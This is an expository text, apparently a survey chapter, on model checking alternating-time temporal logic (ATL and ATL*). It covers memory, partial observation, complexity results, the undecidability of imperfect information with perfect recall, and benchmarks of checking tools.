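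Recent work has not clearly improved on this bound. *Attractors Is All You Need* claims a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games in its subtitle, but the result does not yet seem to be established. *OpenAI Math*, a list of theoretical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes an entry on quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. For parity games, this is the same general class of running time as in 2017.

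In November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which may matter indirectly for parity games. Finding one was among the two open problems that Huiberts discusses in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. A known translation turns parity games into linear programs, but it can produce coefficients with exponentially many digits. Solving such a program would take polynomially many arithmetic steps, but a single step could take exponential time. The new algorithm and this translation are therefore not enough to show that parity games are in P.

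Even a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would leave ATL* model checking 2EXPTIME-complete, since the lower bound applies to every method.

### Paths that end

Parity conditions are needed because paths are infinite. In the finite version of ATL* from _ATL*AS_, the outcome set contains only finite paths that end in a state marked as final. An ordinary finite automaton can then replace the parity automaton. It reads the path and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state.

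Some formulas have a different meaning on finite paths. GF p and FG p, for example, both mean that p is true at the last state. If q₃ is the only final state at the crossing, GF request → GF grant is true on every path that ends at q₃, because request is false there. Xφ is false at the last state for every φ, since there is no next state.

The algorithm combines the model with the finite automaton. A pair (q, s) is safe if q is not final or s is accepting. At an unsafe pair, the play may end with ψ false. The coalition has to avoid unsafe pairs forever, so the algorithm computes the largest solution of Y = Safe ∩ Pre(A, Y), as for G. If the system can continue after a final state, every visit to one counts as a possible end, so ψ has to be true each time.

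A play that never reaches a final state stays safe forever, so it counts as a success for the coalition. This agrees with the definition, because the outcome set excludes such plays. If q₃ is the only final state, a controller that keeps the train out therefore counts as guaranteeing any property, even a contradictory one.

A modeller can prevent this by making sure that every play ends. The cybersecurity model in _ATL*AS_ uses a step counter to limit how long an attack lasts. In its formula ⟨⟨Attacker⟩⟩FG compromised_1, the attacker's goal is that the first server is compromised when time runs out.

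Finite paths make two parts of the procedure easier. Determinising a finite automaton only requires tracking the set of states it could be in, not their order. The remaining game is a safety game, solvable in linear time by computing attractors. In the tool's experiments, checking on finite paths was often several orders of magnitude faster.

The problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete in the worst case. A formula can lead to a nondeterministic automaton of exponential size, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. The example with blocks of bits shows this, because everything the automaton has to store there comes from a finite sequence.

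## When agents forget or cannot see the whole state

In the game built from a parity automaton, a coalition can remember as much as the automaton does. A simple controller may have no memory at all and react only to the current state. At q₁, where the train has made a request, take the formula

⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩(X ¬grant ∧ F grant).

It means that the controller can hold back its grant for a step and still be certain to grant eventually. This is true with perfect recall, because the controller can delay once and then grant. A memoryless controller must do the same thing on every visit to q₁, and all three of its options fail. If it grants, grant is true in the next state. If it denies, the system moves to q₀, where the train may stay forever. If it delays, the system stays at q₁ forever.

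### Memory under full observation

The formula is outside ATL because one coalition operator covers two temporal goals. When agents see the whole state, memory never matters for ATL formulas, because the backward loops find memoryless strategies. For ATL*, finite memory is enough.

Some laws of ATL* fail when agents have no memory. One is the equivalence between ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F p₁ ∧ F p₂) and a formula in which A reaches the two goals one after the other, with a separate coalition operator for each goal. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can walk to the bank or to the shop, and both roads lead back to the crossroads. A memoryless agent always takes the same road, so it cannot visit both places with a single strategy. The second formula is still true, because the agent chooses a new strategy when it reaches the bank.

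Memoryless strategies also make ATL* easier to model check. Such a strategy is a table with one action for each state, so an algorithm can guess it, delete the transitions it rules out and check that all remaining paths satisfy ψ. This check is LTL model checking, which needs only polynomial memory, and the memory needed stays polynomial when the guess is included. As Jamroga explains, the problem is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when all paths satisfy the LTL formula ψ. With perfect recall, the same problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

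Numerical goals can require more than finite memory. The warehouse robots of Najib only have to remember which loading bay they served last. But suppose a single robot earns 1 in every step that it works and 0 in every step that it spends at a charging station, which it must visit infinitely often. It can't charge for two steps in a row. What it can guarantee depends on its memory:

| Memory | Best strategy | Average payoff |
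|---|---|---|
| none | work and charge in turn | 1/2 |
| finite | charge once every k steps, for some fixed k | 1 − 1/k |
| perfect recall | charge at longer and longer intervals | 1 |

Najib proves that these three kinds of strategy form a strict hierarchy in ATL* with mean payoffs. Finite-memory strategies can reach every threshold strictly below the best value possible with perfect recall, but the memory they need may grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator. Here, an average of 99/100 requires a counter with about a hundred values.

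### Observations and uniform strategies

To model partial observation, we add a relation ∼ₐ to the concurrent game structure for each agent a, where q ∼ₐ q′ means that agent a cannot tell q from q′. The agent must have the same available actions in both states, because otherwise it could use them to tell the states apart.

A memoryless strategy is uniform if it gives the same action in all states that look the same to the agent. A perfect-recall strategy is uniform if it gives the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent, meaning that they have equal length and their states look the same at every position. A coalition's joint strategy is uniform if each member's strategy is uniform, so members do not automatically share what they see.

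Alur and colleagues define observation slightly differently, by giving each agent a fixed set of propositions it can see. A formula may only give an agent goals that it can observe. If a cannot see p, they exclude ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p from the language, because a could not tell whether it had succeeded. The definition with ∼ₐ has no such rule, so an agent can reach a goal without noticing.

One example is a safe with two possible codes. Action 1 opens it in state s₁, and action 2 opens it in state s₂. A wrong code changes nothing, and the safe stays open once it has been opened. Agent a can see whether the safe is open but cannot tell s₁ from s₂.

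In standard ATL, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true in both closed states, because the agent has a strategy of entering 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. This strategy is not uniform, so the agent, who cannot tell the two states apart, could not carry it out. Jamroga discusses a similar example by Pierre-Yves Schobbens, in which a guard sets the code of a bank vault and a robber later tries to open it, with a wrong code setting off an alarm. Under the standard semantics, the robber is still able to open the vault.

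The definition of ability itself has to exclude non-uniform strategies. Adding a knowledge operator to the language is not enough, because the robber knows exactly which state the system is in before the guard sets the code, so "the robber knows that the robber can open the vault" also comes out true.

### Having a strategy and knowing how

Uniformity leaves one question open. At s₁, the strategy "always enter 1" is uniform and opens the safe at once, but the agent has no way of knowing that it is the right one. There are two ways to read ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ at a state q:

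- **Objective:** A has a uniform joint strategy that guarantees ψ from q.
- **Subjective:** A has a uniform joint strategy that guarantees ψ from q and from every state that some member of A cannot tell from q.

So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is objectively true but subjectively false at s₁. The objective reading suits a designer who knows the state and can give the agent the right instructions. It is less suitable for judging how secure a safe is. A code of 20 binary digits has over a million possible values, yet a thief still counts as able to open the safe at the first attempt, because one of the possible strategies enters the right code.

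The subjective reading captures what it means to know how to do something. In both closed states some code opens the safe, so the agent knows that a successful strategy exists. It doesn't know how to open the safe at once, because no single code works in both states. Jamroga relates this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how". Formally, the two differ in the order of the quantifiers, since knowing how requires one strategy that succeeds in all possible states, while knowing that only requires each state to have some successful strategy.

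A coalition can know how to achieve a goal in several senses. The subjective clause above requires a strategy that every member can recognise as successful from its own observations. A weaker condition lets the members pool their observations. In Jamroga's example, the right way for a company to start production depends on whether the economy is bad, good for small firms or dominated by a few large ones. The company cannot tell these phases apart. One expert can recognise only the phase dominated by large firms, and another only the bad economy. When the economy is good for small firms, neither expert alone can identify the right strategy, but together they can, because each rules out one of the other two phases.

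### Trying both codes

With perfect recall, the agent can open the safe by entering 1 and then, if it is still closed, 2. A memoryless agent sees the same closed safe after a failed attempt and enters the same code again. At s₁ this gives:

| Formula | Memoryless, objective | Memoryless, subjective | Perfect recall, objective | Perfect recall, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open | true | false | true | false |
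| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open | true | false | true | true |

So once observation is partial, memory matters even for ATL, including in the objective reading. Suppose a guard first chooses between s₁ and s₂. From the state before that choice, every uniform memoryless strategy fails against one of the two codes, whereas a strategy with memory can try both and succeed.

The backward loop for F does not find this strategy. In the subjective reading, Pre(a, Z) must require a single action that leads into Z from every state the agent considers possible. Starting from the open state, the loop looks for a code that opens the safe from both s₁ and s₂, finds none and stops. The fixed-point equation has two solutions here, one with only the open state and one with all three states. The smaller is correct for a memoryless agent and the larger for one with perfect recall.

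In other models the equation itself is false. An example from Jamroga can be retold with a doctor whose patient has one of two diseases, which have the same symptoms but need different treatments. A blood test shows which disease it is, but afterwards the doctor sees only the symptoms again and, without memory, no longer knows the result. A memoryless strategy that responds to the symptoms by ordering the test will do so every time and never treat the patient. If it always gives the same treatment instead, that treatment may be wrong. So ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is subjectively false at the start, but ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩X⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is true, because the doctor can order the test and choose a new strategy while the result is still in view.

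The equation can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a display shows the safe's code for one step and then goes dark, and a wrong code now locks the safe for good. While the display shows 1, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is true, because the agent can decide to enter 1 next. One step later the system is in s₁, and the inner operator in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is evaluated there without the agent's earlier observations. The agent again cannot tell s₁ from s₂, so the whole formula is false, even with perfect recall.

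The outer strategy succeeds because the agent keeps following it after the display goes dark. This works for a memoryless agent too because, as Jamroga points out, the semantics lets agents remember the strategy they are following even if they forget everything else.

### Schobbens' four variants

Schobbens classified the possibilities by what agents see and what they remember. The usual abbreviations use I or i for perfect or imperfect information and R or r for perfect or imperfect recall. On explicit models, the costs are:

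| Variant | Observation | Memory | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | full | perfect recall | P | 2EXPTIME |
| Ir | full | none | P | PSPACE |
| ir | partial | none | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| iR | partial | perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

Where the table names a class, the problem is complete for it. The first row is the standard semantics.

Model checking ATL becomes harder in the third row because an algorithm can no longer choose the action at each state separately, even though an agent that sees less has fewer strategies.

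### Guessing a strategy and checking it

For memoryless agents with partial observation, an algorithm can evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ at a state q as follows:

1. Guess one action for each observation of each member of A.
2. Delete all transitions in which a member would act differently.
3. Check that ψ is true on every remaining path from q or, for the subjective reading, from every state that some member cannot tell from q.

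If ψ contains a single temporal operator, the third step is CTL model checking and takes polynomial time. Checking a formula with one coalition operator is therefore in NP, with the guessed strategy as a short certificate. For nested formulas, the algorithm must first determine where the inner formulas are true and where they are false, and later guesses depend on the results, which places the problem in Δ₂ᵖ. If only propositions are negated, the algorithm can guess all the strategies at the beginning, and the problem stays in NP.

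A real program cannot guess the right strategy, so it has to search for one. Even a single agent with 20 observations and three actions for each has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) uniform memoryless strategies.

Schobbens was the first to show that some such search is probably unavoidable. The problem is NP-hard even for one agent and the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win, because it can encode the question whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. Take (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y). The model has a state for each of the four occurrences of a variable, and in each the agent declares the variable true or false:

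- If the declared value makes this part of the clause true, the game moves to the next clause. After the last clause, the agent wins.
- Otherwise, the game moves to the next part of the same clause. If there is none, the agent loses.

The agent sees only the name of the variable, so a uniform memoryless strategy is an assignment of truth values. It wins from the first state exactly when the assignment makes the whole formula true. Here, calling y true is enough. For the unsatisfiable formula x ∧ ¬x, an agent with full observation could win by calling x true the first time and false the second, but a uniform memoryless strategy has to give the same answer both times.

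If X is the only temporal operator, memory doesn't matter, because only the first action counts. He and colleagues list this case as polynomial in the objective reading, where an algorithm needs to look only at the current state. Jamroga reports that in the subjective reading, coalitions of up to two agents can be checked in polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete for three or more, even without nesting.

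The reason is how many choices remain open. Suppose the coalition has two members and we fix both their actions in the current state. Every other state we must consider looks the same as the current one to at least one member, so that member's action there is fixed too. This leaves at most one member's action open in each state, and an algorithm can settle these choices separately. With three members, two actions can be open in the same state. Whether one of them is good may then depend on the other, which the second agent must also use in every other state that looks the same to it.

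### One agent with perfect recall

An algorithm can still determine what a single agent with partial observation and perfect recall can achieve. The agent's past observations and actions determine the set of states it could be in, and these sets can serve as the positions of a new game. In the safe example, the game starts at {s₁, s₂}. If the agent enters 1 and the safe stays closed, the set shrinks to {s₂}, and entering 2 then opens the safe.

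The agent always knows which set it is in, so the new game has full observation and the backward loop works again. The loop first adds {s₁} and {s₂}, from which one code is enough, and then {s₁, s₂}. But the new game can be much larger than the original, since a model with 20 states has over a million nonempty sets of states.

Alur and colleagues proved that model checking is EXPTIME-complete when every coalition operator contains exactly one agent. It is EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed formula, so the exponential running time comes from the model, whereas in standard ATL* it comes from the formula.

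With two agents, agent 1 cannot plan from a set of possible states alone, because what it should do depends on what agent 2 will do. Agent 2's actions depend on what agent 2 has seen, and agent 1 may know only part of that.

### Why coalitions with perfect recall are undecidable

When agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, no algorithm gives the correct answer for every model and formula. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002 for formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p in turn-based structures, but they relied on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Other researchers cited the result for years before Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

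Their proof uses Turing machines, which have a head that moves along an unbounded tape of cells, reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. Dima and Ţiplea turn a given machine into a finite model with three agents in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true at the start exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm for model checking would therefore also solve the halting problem.

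A finite model cannot store an unbounded tape, so the proof represents each cell by its own path in the tree of histories. Agent 3 controls where the tree branches, which creates as many paths as necessary. The paths lie side by side, with those for cells alternating with those for the separators between them. The current state on a cell's path records the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state. Every second level of the tree, read across, gives the whole tape at one moment of the computation.

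When the head moves, information has to pass from one cell to its neighbour. But these cells are on different paths, which are alternative courses of events and never meet. Uniformity provides the connection. Agent 1 cannot tell the path of a cell from that of the separator to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell this separator from the next cell. Suppose that the head is on a cell in internal state r, and the rules require it to move right and change to r′:

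1. On the cell's path, agent 1 has to take the action "from r to r′, right", because every other action leads to an error state where ok is false.
2. The separator's path looks the same to agent 1, so it takes the same action there. The separator's state now records the move.
3. On the separator's path, agent 2 can avoid the error state only by taking the matching action.
4. The next cell's path looks the same to agent 2, so it takes this action there too. That cell now has the head, in internal state r′.

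For a left move, the two agents swap roles. Both agents must stay idle on the paths of cells far from the head. If the machine halts, every action leads to the error state and the coalition fails. If it never halts, agents 1 and 2 can keep ok true forever by simulating it correctly.

Dima and Ţiplea show that the agents' strategies need only be primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute them using only loops with a limit set in advance. They conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from what the agents cannot see. Their construction works for both the objective and the subjective reading.

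An algorithm can still settle some cases. If a coalition can guarantee F p, its strategy always succeeds within some fixed number of steps, because each history has only finitely many possible next states. A program can therefore try all strategies for one step, then for two, and so on, until it finds one that works. But if no strategy works, this search may never end, and because the problem is undecidable, there is no general way to tell when to stop. For G ok, by contrast, the search is certain to end only when the formula is false.

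### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The simplest solution is to limit agents to a fixed amount of memory, which can be built into the states of the model. This reduces the problem to the memoryless case. Another solution is to assume that all members of a coalition see the same things or share everything they see, so that the coalition can be treated as a single agent.

A less drastic restriction is hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below. _Decidability results for ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall_ (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that model checking ATL* is decidable for all models of this kind. It remains decidable if the ranking changes along a path or temporarily disappears.

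The chain in the undecidability proof does not work when the agents' observations form a hierarchy. If agent 1 sees everything agent 2 sees, then any two paths that look the same to agent 1 also look the same to agent 2. Every path in the chain, including those for the first cell, the separator and the next cell, would then look the same to agent 2. Agent 2 would have to take the same action on all of them, so it could not pass the head to one particular neighbour.

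Berthon and colleagues derive these results from a general theorem that transfers results about games to the logic. ATL* model checking is decidable for a class of models if an algorithm can decide whether a coalition can enforce a given ω-regular goal in those models, and if the class allows any reachable state of a model as a new starting point. The ω-regular goals include everything LTL can express. The proof evaluates coalition operators from the innermost outwards, as for standard ATL*, which works because each inner operator starts with a fresh history.

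This method does not work for strategy contexts, where earlier strategies stay in force, because labels on states cannot record results for infinitely many possible contexts. Berthon and colleagues instead translate the problem into a different logic and show that the problem is decidable if the agents in outer strategy quantifiers see no more than the agents in inner ones. For the server that has to keep one strategy while each client chooses its own, this condition requires every client to see at least as much as the server.

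### Lower and upper bounds

When exact checking takes too much computation or is impossible, an algorithm can instead evaluate two simpler conditions, called the lower and upper bounds. If the lower bound is true, the coalition has the ability the formula describes, and if the upper bound is false, it does not. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

Standard ATL gives an upper bound on what a coalition can achieve under partial observation, because every uniform strategy is also a strategy under full observation. A coalition that fails with full observation therefore also fails with less. For a formula with one coalition operator, computing this bound takes linear time on an explicit model. Negation swaps the upper and lower bounds, which matters in nested formulas.

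The backward loop that failed in the safe example can provide a lower bound. Suppose a single agent wants to reach a goal and can see whether it has done so. In each round, the loop adds a group of states that look the same to the agent only if one action leads from all of them into the current set. If the agent takes that action whenever it sees one of these states, it has a uniform memoryless strategy that moves closer to the goal at every step. In a coalition, one state may look like a second to agent 1, and the second like a third to agent 2. The loop then has to treat all states linked by such a chain as one group and find uniform choices that work for the whole group.

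Three versions of the safe show the possible results for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open at s₁:

| Version | Lower bound | Upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent can look up the code before entering it | true | true | true |
| neither code works any more | false | false | false |
| the original safe | false | true | unknown |

In the first version, looking up the code leads to two states that the agent can tell apart, and the right code works in each. The loop adds these states first, then s₁ and s₂. For the original safe, "unknown" is the only answer that fits both agents with perfect recall and agents without memory, since the formula is subjectively true for the former and false for the latter. The same two bounds apply to both kinds of agent because the lower bound relies on a strategy that needs no memory and the upper bound allows for perfect recall.

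Jamroga also studies such fixed points as a notion of ability in its own right. They describe agents who can always work out what to do next from what they currently see, without having to remember a plan. Such strategies can be built step by step, which keeps the task tractable for small coalitions. As a lower bound, however, the condition can be too strict, because it excludes the agent who reads the code from the display and enters it after the display has gone dark.

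Giving the agent some memory improves the lower bound. The agent can open the original safe if it remembers its previous attempt. Jamroga and colleagues mention an algorithm that approximates perfect recall in a similar way, using bounded recall and a third truth value. For a goal F p, raising the memory limit eventually confirms every ability that exists. In some cases where the ability does not exist, the answer stays "unknown" however high the limit, because otherwise the problem would be decidable.

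In 2019, Damian Kurpiewski, Wojciech Jamroga and Michał Knapik presented STV, a tool for checking strategic abilities under partial observation. Galimullin and colleagues list it alongside MCMAS and the newer VITAMIN (2025) as software for ATL and its extension with knowledge operators. They also note that researchers have used these two logics to verify electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts.

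## How large models are described and how fast tools check them

ATL model checking takes O(m·ℓ) steps, where m is the number of transitions in the model's full transition table and ℓ is the length of the formula. People who model real systems usually write variables and rules instead, and a program generates the table from them. The table can be much larger than the description, so an algorithm that is linear in the size of the table can still take far too long on a description that fits on one page.

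The table grows with the number of agents and the number of variables. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions, and a model with n Boolean variables has up to 2ⁿ states. With 30 variables and 10 agents who have two actions each, the table can have 2⁴⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion.

### When the number of agents varies

Even if a model lists every state, the growth in joint actions can make the transition table at each state very large. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby replace this table with a list of conditions on the agents' actions, each paired with a next state. The system moves to the state paired with the first true condition, and the last condition is always true. At q₁ in the train example, the list could be "if the controller grants, q₂; if it denies, q₀; otherwise, q₁". The list saves no space when only one agent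 has a choice. But if an alarm goes off as soon as any of 30 sensors reports something, two conditions replace more than a billion table entries.

Describing transitions by a list of conditions makes the backward step harder. To decide whether q is in Pre(A, Z), an algorithm must check whether A has actions for which the first true condition leads into Z whatever the other agents do. Suppose every agent has two actions, true and false, and the list at q is "if φ, go to *win*; otherwise, go to *lose*". The members of A set the variables x₁, …, xₙ and the others set y₁, …, yₙ. Then A can force the game to *win* exactly when some choice of the x's makes φ true for every choice of the y's. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP, and the backward step is complete for this class.

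The ATL algorithm needs only polynomially many backward steps, so it runs in polynomial time if it can consult an oracle for Σ₂ᵖ problems. This defines the class Δ₃ᵖ, and Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby proved that ATL model checking is complete for it. Their hardness proof encodes a chain of questions in which each may depend on the answers to earlier ones:

1. At the state for question i, the coalition claims an answer to every earlier question and chooses the x's for question i.
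2. An outside agent either tests this choice or challenges one of the claims.
3. If the coalition claimed that the answer to question j is yes, the game moves to the state for question j, where the coalition has to prove it.
4. If it claimed that the answer is no, the game first passes through a marked state. There, a nested formula requires that the coalition *cannot* win from the state for question j.

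The fourth step needs a negated coalition operator, and negation had caused an error in earlier work. Jamroga and Dix classified the problem as Σ₂ᵖ-complete in their 2005 paper *Do Agents Make Model Checking Explode (Computationally)?*. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby traced the error to the algorithm's handling of negation, which overlooked games that neither side can win, such as the one-round matching game. The Σ₂ᵖ classification is correct only for formulas without negated coalition operators. Jamroga and Dix's later paper gives the classification as Δ₃ᵖ.

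For alternating transition systems, in which each action is a set of states, ATL model checking is only Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Once the coalition has chosen its sets, the possible next states are those that belong to all of them and to at least one set of each outsider. An algorithm can compute these states without searching through the outsiders' replies, so the backward step is NP-complete. ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for all these kinds of model, because the double exponential from the formula outweighs the growth in the number of joint actions.

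If many agents are interchangeable, a modeller can avoid much of this growth. In *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles*, Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues (2013) assign each agent a role at each state and record only how many agents in a role choose each action. In their example, a network detects a stimulus if enough sensors report one. For 30 sensors, this leaves 31 cases instead of 2³⁰. Ten interchangeable agents with three actions each have 66 cases instead of 59,049. ATL formulas keep their truth values, and only the backward step of the standard algorithm has to change. The number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of roles, so the method does not help if every agent is different.

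### When the states are compact too

MOCHA, a model checker from 1998, reads models written as guarded commands. Each command consists of a condition and the new values that an agent may give its variables when the condition is true. A counter with n bits needs only a few commands per bit but has 2ⁿ states. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) studies a simplified version of this language, the Simple Reactive Modules Language.

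ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete for models in this language. The upper bound holds because an algorithm can generate the full table in exponential time and then run the usual loops. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. For these models, ATL model checking is as hard as ATL satisfiability, although model checking is much easier on explicit models.

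Model checking Coalition Logic, where X is the only temporal operator, is PSPACE-complete for the same models. Whether a formula holds depends only on as many steps ahead as it has nested operators, so an algorithm can try the joint actions one after another and remember only the line of play it is currently exploring. Model checking full ATL* stays 2EXPTIME-complete. For a fixed formula, it takes time polynomial in m on an explicit model, so the total stays within doubly exponential time even when m is exponentially large.

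### The corrected result for partial observation

He and colleagues settled the case of uniform memoryless strategies in October 2026. In their compact models, Boolean formulas describe the initial states, the available actions and the transitions, and each agent sees some of the variables. An agent that sees 20 variables may have over a million possible observations. Its strategy needs an action for each observation, so even writing the strategy down can take exponential time.

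This leads to the class NEXP, which is like NP except that the evidence for a yes answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In 2015, Huang, Chen and Su had classified the model checking of ATL and ATL* for such agents as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues showed that both halves of the proof fail:

- **Lower bound:** the proof translated a hard problem into a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X f. In the objective reading, formulas of this kind are no harder than PSPACE.
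- **Upper bound:** the proof used a computation that switches polynomially many times between "there is a choice" and "for every choice". NEXP allows only "there is a choice". The class that allows the switches is AEXP(poly), which contains NEXP and may be larger.

The correct class for both logics is P^NEXP, polynomial time with an oracle for NEXP problems. The algorithm generates the full table and evaluates coalition operators from the innermost outwards. For each operator, it checks at every state whether a suitable uniform strategy exists. The hardness proof again uses a coalition that makes claims and an outsider that can challenge them. The old classification could be right only if NEXP and P^NEXP were equal, in which case every no answer would also have evidence of at most exponential length.

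The subjective reading can be harder to check because the strategy has to succeed from every state that some member considers possible. Suppose one member sees none of the n bits in a state, and several others each see some of them. The first member cannot tell the 2ⁿ combinations apart, so the coalition needs a strategy that works for all of them. The other members may respond differently to each combination they see, and their responses have to work together. A goal that is only one step away can therefore require an exponentially large strategy. In the objective reading, only the action at the current state matters for such a goal, and any available action can be part of some uniform strategy.

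The table compares the two ways of giving the model. The rows on partial observation are for memoryless agents.

| Logic | Explicit model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, full observation | P | PSPACE |
| ATL, full observation | P | EXPTIME |
| Coalition Logic, partial observation, objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic, partial observation, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
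| ATL, partial observation | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL*, partial observation | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge, partial observation | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

On explicit models, ATL* appears to be harder to check than ATL for these agents. He and colleagues suggest this may help explain why MCMAS supports only ATL. On compact models, which MCMAS reads, the two logics are in the same complexity class, so He and colleagues ask whether MCMAS could be extended to ATL* efficiently. The shared class does not settle this, because it describes only the worst case, and the models people check may be far from the worst case for one logic and close to it for the other.

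### How far a current tool gets

_ATL*AS_ presents the first tool built specifically for ATL*. Before that, the practical way to check ATL* formulas was to use MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS for the one-goal fragment of Strategy Logic, which includes ATL*. All experiments with the new tool ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor (2.90 GHz) and 16 GB of memory.

In the first benchmark, two agents can increase a counter or leave it alone. Checking it took over 27 hours with explicit tables, on a model with nearly 500,000 states, and under 1.5 hours with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), on a model with over 3 million. The counter's maximum and the limit on the number of steps were both 800 in the explicit run and both 2,000 in the BDD run. The BDD version's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states, while the explicit version slowed down sharply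 beyond 100,000 states. Two numbers, the counter's value and the step, describe each state completely, so the result is weak evidence of how long less regular models of the same size would take.

The second experiment kept the model at about 1,000 states and made the formula longer:

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩(F p₁ ∧ X(F p₂ ∧ X(F p₃ ∧ …))),

where pᵢ means that the counter equals i. Up to 11 such goals, the running time grew linearly, and from 12 on it grew exponentially. The tool runs three programs in parallel to translate the formula into an automaton and uses whichever finishes first. At 19 goals, all three ran out of resources.

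The cause is the formula, not the model. For this tool, adding a few goals to a formula can matter more than adding a few million states to the model. A deterministic automaton has to record which goals the path has already met, and 19 goals have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets. The translation programs take only the formula as input, so they also handle combinations that a counter can never produce, such as p₁ and p₂ being true at the same time.

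The researchers also implemented the original method by Alur and colleagues, which uses tree automata. It took 7 hours on a counter with only 11 values, and most of that time was spent deciding whether the final automaton accepts any tree. The parity-game method has the same worst-case complexity but is much more practical.

### A comparison with MCMAS-SL[1G]

To compare the two tools, _ATL*AS_ uses a benchmark from the work on MCMAS-SL[1G], in which several processes compete for a shared resource. The formula states that each process has a strategy that never leaves it waiting forever:

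⋀ᵢ ⟨⟨Pᵢ⟩⟩G(waitingᵢ → F ¬waitingᵢ).

| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] (seconds) | _ATL*AS_ (seconds) | First time divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.96 | 1.63 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 49 | 234 | 3.17 | 74 |
| 5 | 113 | 4,339 | 6.85 | 630 |
| 6 | 257 | 60,851 | 21.4 | 2,800 |

With six processes, MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours and the new tool took 21 seconds. The new tool was about 2,800 times as fast, somewhat less than the "four orders of magnitude" mentioned in the paper. It builds smaller automata, uses a newer algorithm for parity games, and handles a simpler logic. The experiment changes all three at once, so it does not show how much each contributes to the speedup.

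The largest model here has only 257 states, and the comparison covers a single family of formulas. Also, a process can stop waiting by giving up, so verifying the property does not show that any process ever gets the resource.

### Defending servers on a budget

The most realistic test is a model of an attack on five servers. One attacker can scan a server, exploit a weakness to get user access and then escalate this to administrator access. Two defenders can monitor a server, remove malicious processes or restore the server completely. Their actions cost money from a shared budget. The test has versions for three kinds of attack: stealing data, tampering with files and making a server unavailable. The tool took less than an hour to check whether the attacker could leave the first server compromised at the end, even when the model had more than a million states.

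The researchers then looked for the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised_1 in a data-theft attack of 10 steps. They tried budgets from 1 to 20 by binary search. The answer depends on how the defenders turn warning signs on a server into a level of suspicion:

| Rule for suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional: scale the weighted warning signs | 10 |
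| Aggressive: assume the worst after any critical sign | 12 |
| Conservative: add up weighted signs and apply thresholds | 14 |
| Diversity: count the different types of sign | 14 |

These budgets guarantee less than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes ensuring that no server remains compromised, but the formula includes only compromised_1. On a finite path, FG also depends only on the last state, so the formula can hold even if the attacker copied the data before the server was restored.

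The model also only approximates the defenders' limited view. With partial observation and perfect recall, the problem would be undecidable in general, so the model gives the defenders full observation and restricts their actions instead. A defender may take certain measures on a server only if its suspicion of that server is high enough. But when several measures are allowed, its strategy can still choose between them using facts a real defender could not know, such as where the attacker is. For example, if two servers look equally suspicious, the defender can restore the right one. The model allows every strategy that uses only what the defenders see, plus others that real defenders could not follow. Real defenders under the same rules may therefore need more money than the table shows, but never less.

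### Strategies short enough to write down

Compact models are small because rules replace a table, and the same idea works for strategies. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The gate controller can keep the train out with

1. if request, deny;
2. if in_gate, reopen;
3. otherwise, wait.

The size of a natural strategy is the total size of its conditions. If "otherwise" counts as one symbol, this strategy has size 3, and it would have the same size in a model with a million states. In the logic NatATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that coalition A has natural strategies of total size at most k that guarantee ψ. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano introduced NatATL to describe agents, including people, who can follow only simple plans.

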